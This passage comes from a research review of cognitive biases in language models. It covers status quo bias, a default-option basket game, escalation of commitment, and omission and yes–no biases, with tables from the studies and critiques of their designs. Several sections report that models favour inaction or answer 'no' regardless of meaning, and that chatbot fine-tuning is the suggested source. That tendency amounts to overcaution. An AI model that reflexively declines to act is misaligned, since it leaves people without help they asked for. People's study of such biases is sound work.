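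Other teams have reused the benchmark without adding much on this point. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulating groups of AI agents, reproduced the benchmark's scores with a mean absolute error of 0.04, compared with 0.24 for a simple baseline. This suggests that the scores are repeatable, but the error is an average over many biases, so it doesn't show how closely the status quo score matched. A faithful rerun also wouldn't reveal a flaw in the wording of the tests.

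Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, gave the tests to GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, none of them newer than 2024. Their main results combine status quo bias with anchoring and other errors of judgment, and show average shifts of −4.3, −7.7 and −2.7 percentage points. These figures cannot confirm a preference for change, because the paper defines a shift as the difference between a prompt with a trigger for the bias and one without, whereas both prompts in the status quo test contain the label.

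*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (October 2026) tests six biases, but status quo bias is not one of them. None of these studies gives a separate status quo score for a model released in 2025 or 2026, so the evidence for a preference for change still comes from models that are now at least two years old.

### Possible reasons for the preference

Switching costs cannot explain the result, because a model that assumed them would have favored the current option. The preference for change may therefore be stronger than measured.

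The managerial setting is a more promising explanation. A company that asks a manager to choose between its present carrier and another one presumably has some doubt about the present carrier. That inference would favour the alternative, even though the prompt reports no problem. A public commission has to set its budget whether or not anything is wrong, so the road safety question is weaker evidence of a problem. Business writing also tends to praise managers who innovate, and a model given the role of a manager may favour change as a result.

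The published tests can only partly check this. Anyone can rerun them to see whether scores differ between, say, marketing managers and quality managers. But every scenario involves a manager, so the data can't show how managers compare with other roles. Researchers could use the software to make that comparison, since the paper includes an example in which a cardiologist decides on a patient's treatment.

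The label may also have connotations. If the template uses the words "status quo", a model may associate them with phrases such as "challenge the status quo", while "alternative" sounds fresh. Like Horton's 2026 test, the benchmark has no neutral framing for this bias, so it cannot separate a dislike of one label from a liking for the other. A later version could usefully replace "the status quo" with "the option now in use".

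A related possibility is that the models recognised a textbook exercise on status quo bias and overcorrected. If they overcorrected for well-known biases in general, they should also have negative scores on the others. But their average scores were +0.41 for framing, +0.39 for anchoring and +0.33 for loss aversion, and slightly positive for escalation of commitment. Overcorrection would therefore have to be specific to the status quo test, perhaps because its label reveals the purpose.

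GPT-4o wrote the options, but this is less of a concern than it may seem. If it made one option much more attractive, a model would choose that option under both labels and score zero. Some options may not suit both labels, as when a prompt presents "introduce a new ordering system" as the current state of affairs. A model might then ignore the label, but this would also move its score toward zero rather than make it negative. GPT-4o's own score was close to the average, so writing the tests does not seem to have made it answer them unusually. Still, no other model wrote a comparison set, and a habit in GPT-4o's phrasing could have affected all twenty models.

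The free-form reasoning before each answer could matter more. A model that weighs both options in writing may list problems with the present arrangement and opportunities in the alternative, and then choose the alternative on that basis. Every model reasoned before answering, so the published scores do not measure what the models would choose without reasoning. Testing that would require running the same prompts again and asking for an immediate answer.

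Finally, the decisions differ from the road safety question because the managers choose between two options instead of four and, unlike Horton's personas, have no stated beliefs. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that status quo bias in people grew with the number of options and shrank when people had a stronger preference for one of them. Offering only two options should therefore weaken the bias, but the human results give no reason to expect a preference for change.

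## Default options in a game with measurable payoffs

In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) gave eight models a game that awards points, unlike the road safety and management questions. Half of the rounds offer a default option. Six of the models chose the default more often than people did. When they chose it, these models also earned at least as many points as people, so their choice is less obviously a mistake.

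The researchers, who work at MIT and Dartmouth College, call the default a nudge, meaning a change in how a choice is presented that steers people without removing any option. An early version of the work, *Superficial Alignment, Subtle Divergence, and Nudge Sensitivity in LLM Decision-Making* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2024), tested only the default. The two later papers also tested other nudges, and *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) extended the experiment to fourteen models.

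### The rules

In each round, the player chooses one of several baskets. Every basket contains a few types of prize, and the player knows how many points each type is worth but not how many prizes of each type a basket holds. The game shows this as a table with a row for each type of prize, a column for each basket and a question mark in every cell. Before choosing a basket, the player can reveal as many cells as they like, or none, and loses 2 points for each cell revealed.

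If a prize of type i is worth pᵢ points, the chosen basket holds nᵢ of them, and the player has revealed r cells, then

net earnings = p₁n₁ + p₂n₂ + … + pₖnₖ − 2r

Each game has two or five baskets and two or five types of prize. A basket holds between 0 and 10 prizes of each type, with an average of 5. The point values of the types always add up to 30, so a basket chosen blindly is worth 5 × 30 = 150 points on average.

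The instructions to the players include this example, in which the player has revealed three cells for 6 points:

| Prize | Basket 1 | Basket 2 | Basket 3 | Basket 4 | Basket 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 23 points | ? | 4 | ? | 5 | ? |
| B: 7 points | ? | ? | 3 | ? | ? |

If every hidden cell counts as the average value of 5, Basket 2 is worth 4 × 23 + 5 × 7 = 127 points, Basket 3 is worth 136 and the other three are worth 150 each. The player rules out Baskets 2 and 3 and takes Basket 4, which turns out to hold five A prizes and four B prizes. These are worth 5 × 23 + 4 × 7 = 143 points, which leaves 137 after the cost of the three cells. A blind choice would have earned 150 on average.

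In rounds with a default, players first see an offer of the basket with the most prizes in total, described as the one that pays the most when all prizes are equally valuable. Accepting it ends the round at no cost. Players who decline continue as usual and can still choose that basket later. Control rounds have no offer, but the researchers still count how often players choose the basket that would have been the default.

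The models received the table as text and called software functions to reveal a cell, choose a basket, or accept or decline the default. They played 340 rounds under each of several prompts. The human results come from an earlier experiment with the same game, in which each person played 32 scored rounds and earned one US cent for every 30 points.

### When accepting the default is right

The default is a better basket than average, however unevenly the game divides the 30 points among the prizes. Suppose it holds N prizes of k types. The game doesn't favour valuable types over cheap ones when it fills the baskets, so the expected number of each type is N ÷ k. The expected value of the default is therefore

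(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) × N ÷ k = 30N ÷ k

With five types, an average basket holds 25 prizes, and each additional prize adds 6 points to the expected value. The player doesn't know N but does know that no other basket has more prizes.

Another example from the instructions has two baskets and five types of prize, worth 3, 6, 8, 10 and 3 points. Basket 1 holds 23 prizes worth 129 points in total, and Basket 2 holds 31 prizes worth 182. If the game offered Basket 2 as the default, a player who accepted it would earn 182 points. A player who first revealed all ten cells would choose the same basket but earn 162, because the game would deduct 20 points for revealing them.

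The default can also be a bad choice. For example, if prize A is worth 23 points and prize B is worth 7, a default basket with four A prizes and nine B prizes is worth 155 points, while another basket with seven A prizes and four B prizes is worth 189. The default has more prizes, but most of them are B prizes. A player who revealed the A prizes in both baskets would lose 4 points and gain 34 by switching.

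A player who wants as many points as possible, as the instructions ask, should reveal a cell only if it is likely enough to improve the final choice. Take the game with prizes worth 23 and 7 points again, and suppose that a basket holds six A prizes with a probability of 20%, seven with a probability of 10%, and otherwise five or fewer. (These probabilities are invented, but they fit an average of 5.) Without a default, every basket has an expected value of 150. If the player reveals the number of A prizes in one basket and finds six, its expected value rises to 173, and if there are seven, it rises to 196. Otherwise the player can take another basket worth 150. The expected gain from looking is

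0.2 × 23 + 0.1 × 46 = 9.2 points

This is well above the cost of 2 points, so the player should look.

Suppose the game offers a default with an expected value of 180. The other basket beats it only if it has seven A prizes, which would make it 16 points better. The expected gain from looking is 0.1 × 16 = 1.6 points, which is less than the cost. The same player, with the same attitude to risk, should buy information when there is no default and accept the default when there is one.

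The benchmark in both papers extends this reasoning to whole sequences of reveals. It comes from a resource-rational model, which takes into account the effort of learning about the options. At each step, the model selects which cell to reveal next, if any, to maximize the expected value of the final basket minus the cost of all reveals. Its optimum is about 183.6 points, compared with 150 for a random choice.

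### How often the models chose the default

In control rounds, 51% of the time people chose the basket that would have been the default. When the game offered it as the default, they chose it 88% of the time. These shares include players who declined the offer but chose the same basket later. The table gives the results for the preprint's eight models, which were released between 2023 and early 2025. The 100% figure for GPT-4o mini comes from the 2026 article.

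| Player | Chose the default when offered | Net earnings without a default | Net earnings with a default |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 160.9 | 174.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99% | 146.5 | 179.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 143.0 | 179.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 162.7 | 179.5 |
| o3-mini | 100% | 158.9 | 179.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 148.3 | 179.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 94% | 151.1 | 177.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89–91% | 159.6 | 175.6 |
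| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89–91% | 163.0 | 178.3 |

In control rounds, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the would-be default 33% of the time, compared with about 35% for random choice if the game used its four table sizes equally often. GPT-4o mini chose it 58% of the time, which is not significantly different from people's 51%, and the other models were also close to people. Offering that basket as the default raised the share choosing it by about 37 percentage points for people and by roughly 50 for GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

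When there was a default, four models accepted it in every round and spent nothing, so each earned 179.5 points, the average value of a default basket. People looked around more and earned about five points less, although the difference is not statistically significant. Cherep and colleagues call a model hypersensitive when it responds more strongly than people do, which in this game does not necessarily mean that it responds more strongly than it should.

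Unlike the models that always accepted the default, Gemini 1.5 Pro always declined it at the start of the round when its prompt had no examples of human play, but it often chose the same basket later. This suggests that it used the hint about the number of prizes even though it turned down the offer. Declining was slightly wasteful, since Gemini earned about four points less than the models that always accepted, which is the amount deducted for two reveals.

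The 2026 article adds six models from 2025: o3, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 mini chose the default 99% of the time, but the other five did not differ significantly from people. Without a default, the six earned between 160 and 167 points, and GPT-5 earned significantly more than people. With a default, nearly all fourteen models earned between 175 and 179. The results for the older models barely changed, although the researchers switched to a different kind of regression. The main new finding is that strong reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before acting, can respond to a default about as much as people do.

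### Whether accepting was a mistake

The preprint separates rounds in which the default was the best basket from rounds in which another basket was better. Most models accepted the default at a high rate in both kinds of round. People accepted it less often, but they too made little distinction between good and bad defaults.

According to the 2026 article, a well-calibrated player's response should depend on whether the default is actually attractive. This standard is demanding because every cell is still hidden when the player is offered the default, and the player can't tell a good default from a bad one without paying. Expected utility theory judges the choice by what the player knew at the time, so a choice can be right even if the basket turns out to be poor.

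The player can, however, see the prize values. If all five types are worth 6 points, the default is certain to be the best basket or tied for best, so looking is a waste. If one type is worth 26 points and the others 1 point each, the total number of prizes is a poor guide to which basket is best, and looking makes more sense. A fairer test would therefore check whether players accept the default less often as the values become more unequal. The preprint measures this inequality but uses it to analyse earnings, not acceptance.

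A model that accepts every default doesn't adjust to the prize values, so it must make mistakes in some rounds. Always accepting earns an average of 179.5 points a round. If the optimum of 183.6 points also applies to rounds with a default, the average loss would be only about four points a round, compared with almost nine for people.

Always accepting the default works well in this game because the researchers chose a good one. If they had picked the basket at random, the same habit would earn about 150 points, less than GPT-4o earned by looking for itself. Results from the other nudges suggest that many models would accept a random default too. When the game suggested a random basket at the start of a round, people took it 35% of the time, and several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took it significantly more often. When the game charged less to reveal one randomly chosen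 type of prize, and that type was not the most valuable, people began with it 57% of the time, compared with 83% for GPT-4o and 100% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Since models follow other cues as well as defaults, some of them probably accepted the default because of that tendency, not because they had worked out that it was worth taking.

### How much information the models bought

The control rounds provide clearer evidence of bad decisions. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always chose a basket without revealing anything, and it earned about as much as it would have by choosing at random. GPT-4o mini revealed a great many cells, often in multiples of five, as if uncovering whole rows or columns. It earned 143 points, less than it would have averaged by choosing at random.

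In the largest table, with five baskets and five types of prize, revealing all 25 cells uses up 50 points, more than the 34 points that separate the optimum from a random choice. A player who reveals them all will usually find the best basket but lose the benefit of finding it.

Cherep and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, D, to compare how many cells people and models revealed per round. D is the largest gap, across all possible numbers of reveals, between the shares of human and model rounds with that many reveals or fewer. It ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. If 80% of people's rounds but 30% of a model's had four reveals or fewer, D would be at least 0.5.

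With only the basic instructions, D was between 0.71 and 0.76 for the GPT models, 0.37 for o3-mini, 0.42 for the Gemini models and between 0.39 and 0.53 for the Claude models. D does not show whether the models or people revealed too much, or whether the difference reduced earnings. Without a default, GPT-4o earned as much as people even though its pattern of reveals differed from theirs. People also fell well short of the optimum, earning 161 points in the control rounds.

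GPT-4o mini gained almost 37 points when the game offered a default, while people gained 14. GPT-4o mini had more to gain because it was so bad at searching, and accepting the default stopped it from wasting points. A large increase in earnings therefore doesn't show that a model evaluated the offer well.

### Reasoning first and examples of human play

The researchers also tried two changes to the prompt. The first, chain-of-thought prompting, asked the models to reason before they acted. In the default experiment, it barely changed how closely the models' reveals matched those of people, and the models remained sensitive to the default.

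For the second change, the researchers gave the models records of twelve rounds played by people: six without a default, three in which the person accepted the default and three in which the person declined it. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not process such a long prompt, and the researchers left out Claude 3.5 Sonnet because of the cost. The examples brought the reveals of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o3-mini closer to those of people, and D fell to between 0.16 and 0.34. For the other models, D stayed between 0.44 and 0.61. Gemini 1.5 Pro also began to accept some defaults at the start of a round.

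The examples were not typical of human play, however. Half of those with a default showed someone declining it, although people ended up with the default 88% of the time. The researchers also used only rounds in which the person had revealed at least one cell. Such examples should, if anything, encourage a model to decline the default and search, yet the strong response to defaults remained. The 2026 article is less positive about this method than the preprint and concludes that neither change to the prompt had much effect on how the models searched.

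The amount of reasoning a model did made a bigger difference. For some newer models, users can set the reasoning effort, which limits how much text the model generates while working on a problem. Cherep and colleagues found that GPT-5 chose the default 99% of the time at the minimal setting and less often at higher settings. At the medium setting, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all chose the default less often than people did.

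In the default game, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much to run at low effort as at minimal effort, and more than 100 times as much at medium effort. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much with a default as without one, even though accepting the offer ends the round immediately. The researchers suggest that the model may have used the extra effort to evaluate the offer.

The extra reasoning was probably not worthwhile in this game. Always accepting the default earns an average of 179.5 points per round and the best possible player earns 183.6, so reasoning can add at most about four points to that average. Reasoning would help much more if the default were random, or if a seller had chosen it for the seller's own benefit. Choosing the default less often is therefore not an improvement in itself, because a model that rejects good defaults also loses points.

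### A default that is also a recommendation

"Recommended basket", the term in the game's instructions, is more accurate than "default" or "status quo option". A default usually takes effect if the chooser does nothing, but in this game the model has to call a function to accept or decline the basket. The basket is not a status quo option either, because the player doesn't already own it.

The comparison with control rounds also can't isolate the effect of the label. Malberg and colleagues moved only the label, whereas the offer in this game adds a label, a free hint about which basket has the most prizes, and a chance to finish without paying for information. The increase from 51% to 88% or 100% combines all three effects, and it doesn't violate frame invariance because the two kinds of round give the player different information.

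The Stanford economists Bernheim and Mueller-Gastell point out that standard theory ignores default options because it assumes that they do not affect what consumers want or can get, but that this assumption fails if choosing takes effort. People playing the basket game also spend time and attention, which their net earnings do not include. They earned one cent for every 30 points, so the five points they lost relative to always accepting were worth less than a fifth of a cent, which gave them little reason to play carefully. Their play is therefore a weak standard of rational behaviour for the models.

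The game could test for status quo bias with a few changes. The player would start each round with a randomly chosen basket, described as the one they currently hold, and could exchange it for free. Every basket would have an expected value of 150 points before the player revealed anything, so a preference for the current one could not come from a hint about its quality. The control version would give the same information without saying that the player holds any of the baskets. The experiment could also show whether describing a basket as currently held makes models stop looking too early, or keep it after they have found a better one, and how many points they lose as a result.

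## Staying with a failing investment and choosing not to act

In the basket game, accepting a default and declining it each required a function call. In everyday life, staying with the current option usually takes no action, so people who seem attached to it may only be reluctant to act. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting, and it makes people favor whatever happens if they do nothing.

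Suppose someone holds medical insurance policy A and will keep it unless she asks for policy B. Status quo bias and omission bias both favour A. Now suppose the insurer will move her to B unless she objects. Status quo bias favours objecting, because A is her current policy, but omission bias favours doing nothing, which gives her B.

Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, gave 25 people choices about insurance, student loans, library rules, bank accounts and restaurant vouchers. The participants first adjusted the options until they seemed equally attractive. They then chose between them with no status quo mentioned, and later learned that one option was current and would be replaced by the other unless they objected. They let a current option they had preferred be replaced 27% of the time, but objected to a replacement they had preferred only 10% of the time. Some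 of these reversals must be random, since the options were nearly equal, but chance doesn't explain why so many more went toward inaction.

A larger experiment with 50 people used nine versions of each question, which separately varied the current option and the option that required action. When only the required action changed, 72% of the reversals in people's choices favoured inaction. When only the current option changed, 51% favoured the status quo, which is no better than chance. However, when both options required a key press, so that nobody could choose by doing nothing, 62% of the reversals favoured the status quo. The 1988 questionnaire also required an answer either way, as do most tests of language models. Omission bias therefore accounts for much of the human attachment to the current state, but probably not all of it.

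Expected regret may be part of the reason. Ritov and Baron asked 20 students to rank how bad several investors would feel after missing out on $1,200. Frank had let his manager switch his shares, while Henry had objected to a switch. Most students thought Henry would feel worse, although he had kept his shares.

### Investing again in a failing division

Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into one's own earlier decision after evidence that it is failing. It resembles status quo bias because the decision-maker stays on an existing course, but status quo bias can also occur when someone else chose that course or when it is going well.

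In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) tested for escalation in o4-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025. They adapted a classic experiment in which a financial executive gives $10 million of research money to one of a company's two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. Five years later, the executive sees how the divisions have done and divides another $20 million between them.

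A failing division comes closer to an objectively worse current state than any split of the road safety budget does, because the prompt names the goal (future earnings) and gives evidence about it. Suppose each new dollar is expected to return $0.90 in the failing division and $1.10 in the other. If the failing division gets x million dollars, the expected return in millions, minus the original investment, is

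0.9x + 1.1(20 − x) − 10 = 12 − 0.2x

Every million given to the failing division costs $0.2 million. The original $10 million is the same for every value of x, so it can't affect which division should get the money.

These returns are invented, however, and the executive in the experiment doesn't know the real ones. The prompt's figures cover past performance, not the return on further research, and a struggling division might benefit more from research than a healthy one. The return on each extra dollar may also fall as a division gets more money, which would justify a split. So giving some money to the failing division is not a mistake in itself.

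In the first 2,000 runs, o4-mini either made the original investment itself or took over from a predecessor who had made it. The table shows how much of the $20 million went, on average, to the division that received the original investment. Each average covers 500 runs.

| Who made the original investment | Division did well | Division did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $14.41 million | $4.65 million |
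| A predecessor | $14.19 million | $5.18 million |

People in the original experiment invested most when they were responsible for a decision that had gone badly. The model invested least in that case, though only $0.53 million less than when a predecessor had made the failed decision. Omission bias can't explain either result, because the executive has to allocate the money somewhere.

This is good evidence that responsibility for the first decision didn't make o4-mini escalate. But it doesn't test status quo bias, because in every run one division had already received the $10 million. A neutral version would show the same earnings figures without any earlier investment, and the failing division might then get either more or less than $4.65 million.

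In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) also found that money already spent had no effect on the decisions of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The result was the same whether or not the prompt named the experiment, and for both textbook cases and invented projects. Bose puts the effect in people at about 35 percentage points, and cites an earlier comparison of eight other models that also found weak or negligible effects.

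Barkett and colleagues then made o4-mini an adviser. In 2,000 runs, the model gave its opinion on a proposal from a vice-president who had made the original investment. The proposal was either to reinvest in the same division or to move to the other one.

| How the division had done | Supported reinvesting | Supported moving away |
|---|---|---|
| Well | 5.6% | 85.8% |
| Badly | 0% | 12.6% |

The model never supported putting more money into a failing division, but it rarely supported leaving one either. It usually agreed with leaving a division that was doing well, which doesn't look like the rational cost-benefit reasoning the researchers attribute to it. Their summary figure of 26% support for escalation is misleading because it counts agreement with either plan. The model supported reinvesting in 28 of 1,000 cases, or 2.8%.

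The results changed when two copies of the model discussed the investment over three rounds of messages. The original investment had gone badly in all 500 of these runs. Barkett and colleagues counted escalation in 46.2% of the 249 runs where one copy was the vice-president and the other an assistant who could only advise, and in 99.2% of the 251 runs where the two were peers who decided jointly.

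These percentages need checking against the raw data. The paper doesn't state how much money the failing division had to receive for a run to count as escalation. It also reports the average share given to Consumer Products as 0.462 under the unequal hierarchy and 0.992 among peers, which are the same numbers as the escalation rates. Those averages would give an overall share of about 0.73, but the paper reports 0.487, so at least one of the three must be wrong. In their discussion, the researchers even group this experiment with those in which the model behaved rationally. If the escalation rates are correct, peers may have reinforced each other's first suggestion, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

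The final 2,000 runs combined several pressures in one prompt. The model played a vice-president of finance who had championed one of two divisions for more than twenty years. That division was declining while the other was gaining momentum. The executive's stock options depended on the failing division, and their job and reputation were at risk. They were also going through a divorce and paying for a child's college education. Asked to divide $50 million between the divisions, the model gave the failing one 68.95% on average, or about $34.5 million. It gave that division at least 60% in 97.45% of runs.

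The number of runs makes this result look more precise than it is. The lower quartile of the answers equals the median, at 64.61%, and the upper quartile equals the maximum, at 83.6%. At least half of the 2,000 answers were therefore one of these two figures, and the average and spread suggest the share was much higher.

Barkett and colleagues also compare the average with an even split, but they include no control version in which the same executive chooses without the twenty years of loyalty, or without the stock options. An executive whose wealth depends on a division has a selfish reason to fund it, even if the company would do better otherwise. The model may also have predicted what such a character would do, as may have happened with Horton's personas and the road safety budget. The 68.95% could reflect any mixture of self-interest, role-play, escalation and status quo bias, and the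 design can't separate them.

### Inaction in moral dilemmas

The largest differences between people and models appear in moral questions. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with four models from 2023 and 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In the first of its four studies, 285 Americans from a representative sample and the four models answered 22 questions. Thirteen were moral dilemmas that set costs and benefits against a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine were collective action problems that set self-interest against the good of the group, such as whether to save water in a drought.

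The models endorsed inaction in the moral dilemmas more often than people did. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the models did so whether or not the action would have broken a moral rule. Simple respect for rules therefore doesn't explain the result.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that models preferred inaction when answering questions about helping others. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time on average when it didn't. The gap of about 49 percentage points is a better measure of the models' preference for inaction than the 99.25% alone, which would overstate it because the models were also more altruistic than people.

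One question is about a job that you hate but that helps many people. Staying requires no action and keeps the current state, so omission bias and status quo bias both favour staying. For questions like this one, the design can't show how much each bias contributes to the preference for inaction.

GPT-4o and several Llama 3.1 models also took the management tests by Malberg and colleagues, where they favoured change. If these models had a general preference for the current state, they would have favoured it in both studies. The management tests ask the model to pick one of two business options, neither of which is to do nothing. The moral questions include inaction as an option, often as a way to avoid direct responsibility for harm. That difference could explain why the same models leaned in opposite directions, although the two studies also differ in subject, wording and scoring.

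According to *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, the researchers asked the models to emulate people's decisions or to advise on them. These roles complicate the comparison with people, because emulating people badly is a different fault from giving biased advice.

### The yes–no effect

Many models also answered "no" too often, regardless of what "no" meant. Cheung and colleagues found this in their second study, with 474 new participants, after they reworded the dilemmas. They found it again in a third study, which had 491 participants and used everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

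404 Media illustrates the problem with a roommate who needs help when you have an important meeting. If you are already on the call, helping requires you to leave it. If the meeting hasn't started and you are sitting with your roommate, helping only requires you to stay. In each situation, you can ask about either choice, which gives four questions. The table shows the answers that would result from three simple habits.

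| Situation and question | Always help | Never act | Always answer "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the call: do you leave to help? | Yes | No | No |
| On the call: do you stay on the call? | No | Yes | No |
| With your roommate: do you go to the meeting? | No | No | No |
| With your roommate: do you stay and help? | Yes | Yes | No |

Asking about staying, as well as about leaving and going, makes it possible to tell a reluctance to act from a habit of answering "no". But status quo bias would produce the same answers as "never act" in all four rows, because doing nothing always keeps you where you are.

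Rewording the Reddit questions changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, according to 404 Media, while the four models' answers changed by 9.8 to 33.7 points. The direction varied by model. In an early version of the paper, Cheung and colleagues named GPT-4o as an exception to the tendency to answer "no".

The yes–no effect violates frame invariance more clearly than the preference for inaction does. Someone who believes that causing harm is worse than allowing it can apply that belief consistently, but it is much harder to defend leaving the call when asked "do you stay?" and staying on it when asked "do you leave?" The effect is not status quo bias, because the current state is the same under both wordings.

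A tendency to answer "no" also appears in other kinds of questions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in English, replacing the neutral labels A and B with "yes" and "no" raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) reports that just relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed the models' moral judgements.

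*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested whether newer models still have the problem. The study covered twenty moral dilemmas and ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, with different amounts of reasoning, in about 1.35 million trials. The questions asked whether the model approved or opposed a course of action, and listed either "yes" or "no" first.

Let d₁ be the effect of the wording when "yes" comes first and d₂ the effect when "no" comes first. Negative values mean a pull toward "no", and the largest possible pull is 1. The two values give separate measures for the word and its position:

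word effect = (d₁ + d₂) ÷ 2

position effect = (d₁ − d₂) ÷ 2

With its extended reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a d₁ of −0.91, made up of a word effect of −0.70 and a position effect of −0.21. The word effect favored "no", and the position effect favored whichever answer came last. Both therefore favored "no" when "yes" came first. When "no" came first, the position effect favored "yes" and partly offset the word effect, for a total of −0.49.

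Replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels revealed a tendency to affirm whatever the question proposed. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed this tendency with an effect of 0.42, although its word effect was close to zero. It leaned toward approving when asked whether it approved, and toward opposing when asked whether it opposed. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one such effect, although all of them were small in Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning. The newer models therefore still have the problem, but they no longer all tend to answer "no".

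### When doing nothing changes the outcome

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a larger test for omission bias because they considered Cheung and colleagues' 13 moral dilemmas too few. Each of their 218 scenarios has two versions, with opposite outcomes if the model does nothing. In one scenario, a driver has hit a deer and is with a friend who knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the model must decide whether to tell him to proceed. In the second, he is about to kill the deer, and the model must decide whether to stop him.

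To end the deer's suffering, a model should answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. To keep the deer alive, it should answer "no" and then "yes". Answering "no" to both means choosing inaction even though the deer lives in one version and dies in the other. Lee and colleagues count only this pattern as omission bias, and count "yes" to both as a bias toward action.

| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
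|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

A model that answered at random would choose inaction in both versions 25% of the time and action in both another 25%, so the difference between those two columns is more informative than the inaction rate alone. Seven of the eight models leaned toward inaction, but Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned toward action. In each of the three families with two model sizes, the larger model chose inaction in both versions less often than the smaller one.

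The percentages are higher than they would be for an ordinary set of moral questions because the researchers kept only scenarios on which a language model gave conflicting answers when it answered from the standpoint of five schools of moral philosophy. On average, the eight models chose inaction in both versions of these scenarios about 30% of the time, compared with 17% for a random sample of all valid scenarios.

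This design partly separates inaction from the current state, as the insurance example does. The deer is alive when the friend is about to kill it, so keeping it alive requires action. A model biased toward that state would answer "no" when the friend is waiting and "yes" when he is about to act. The test doesn't count this pattern as omission bias, but it can't measure status quo bias either, because a principled objection to killing the deer would produce the same answers. If the status quo instead means the course of events already under way, letting the friend proceed preserves it, so omission bias and status quo bias again predict the same choice.

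The test also has the yes–no problem, because inaction is always the "no" answer. A model that answers "no" to everything would get the highest possible score for omission bias. Given the size of the yes–no effects in other studies, some of the 55% for Gemma 3 12B could come from a tendency to answer "no". Asking "Will you let your friend continue?" as well as "Will you stop your friend?" would show how much.

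### Pretrained and fine-tuned versions of Llama

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find out which stage of training produces the two biases. One had only learned to predict text (pretraining). Another had been trained further, or fine-tuned, to work as a chatbot. The third, Centaur, had instead been fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. According to Dolan, both biases were strong in the chatbot version, but the other two did not show them.

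The comparison suggests that chatbot training, not pretraining, introduced both biases in this family. Maier told Dolan that the cause was training the model to behave in ways the company and its users considered good for a chatbot. Centaur's result fits this explanation because it shows that fine-tuning does not always produce the biases.

The evidence comes from only one family of models. A pretrained model may also answer dilemmas so erratically that its errors cancel out, making it look unbiased. Itzhak and colleagues found that status quo scores could change direction between training runs on the same data, so differences between single versions may partly reflect chance. The evidence also doesn't show which part of chatbot training matters, whether the examples of good answers, users' ratings, or something else.

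## Where the bias may come from and what reduces it

Chatbot training may explain why Llama 3.1 preferred inaction in moral dilemmas, but status quo bias has other possible causes. A model may copy the choices people make in its training text, recall famous experiments, or react to the wording of a particular prompt. Most of the evidence comes from studies of other biases, especially loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

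### Pretraining and later training

Itzhak and colleagues trained OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each other's instruction data to find out which stage of training produces biases. They scored each version on 32 biases and compared the sets of scores. Versions trained on the same instruction data should have similar scores if that data caused the biases, while versions of the same pretrained model should have similar scores if pretraining caused them.

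The versions' biases were grouped more by original model than by instruction data. The team measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when members of a group are much closer to each other than to members of other groups. Grouping the versions by original model gave 0.104, grouping them by instruction data gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral trained by other developers showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining, but 0.104 is a low score, so versions of the same model still differed a lot.

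The status quo scores don't show this pattern clearly. Averaged over three runs, each model's scores leaned noticeably in one direction with the data its own developers had used, but not with other data. T5's average depends on a single run.

The general result is compatible with the one for Llama 3.1. Flan and Tulu-2 consist of instructions with example answers, but chatbots usually also learn from people's ratings of their answers. If those ratings make a model cautious, swapping one set of examples for another would not reveal that effect.

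### Lotteries in invented currencies

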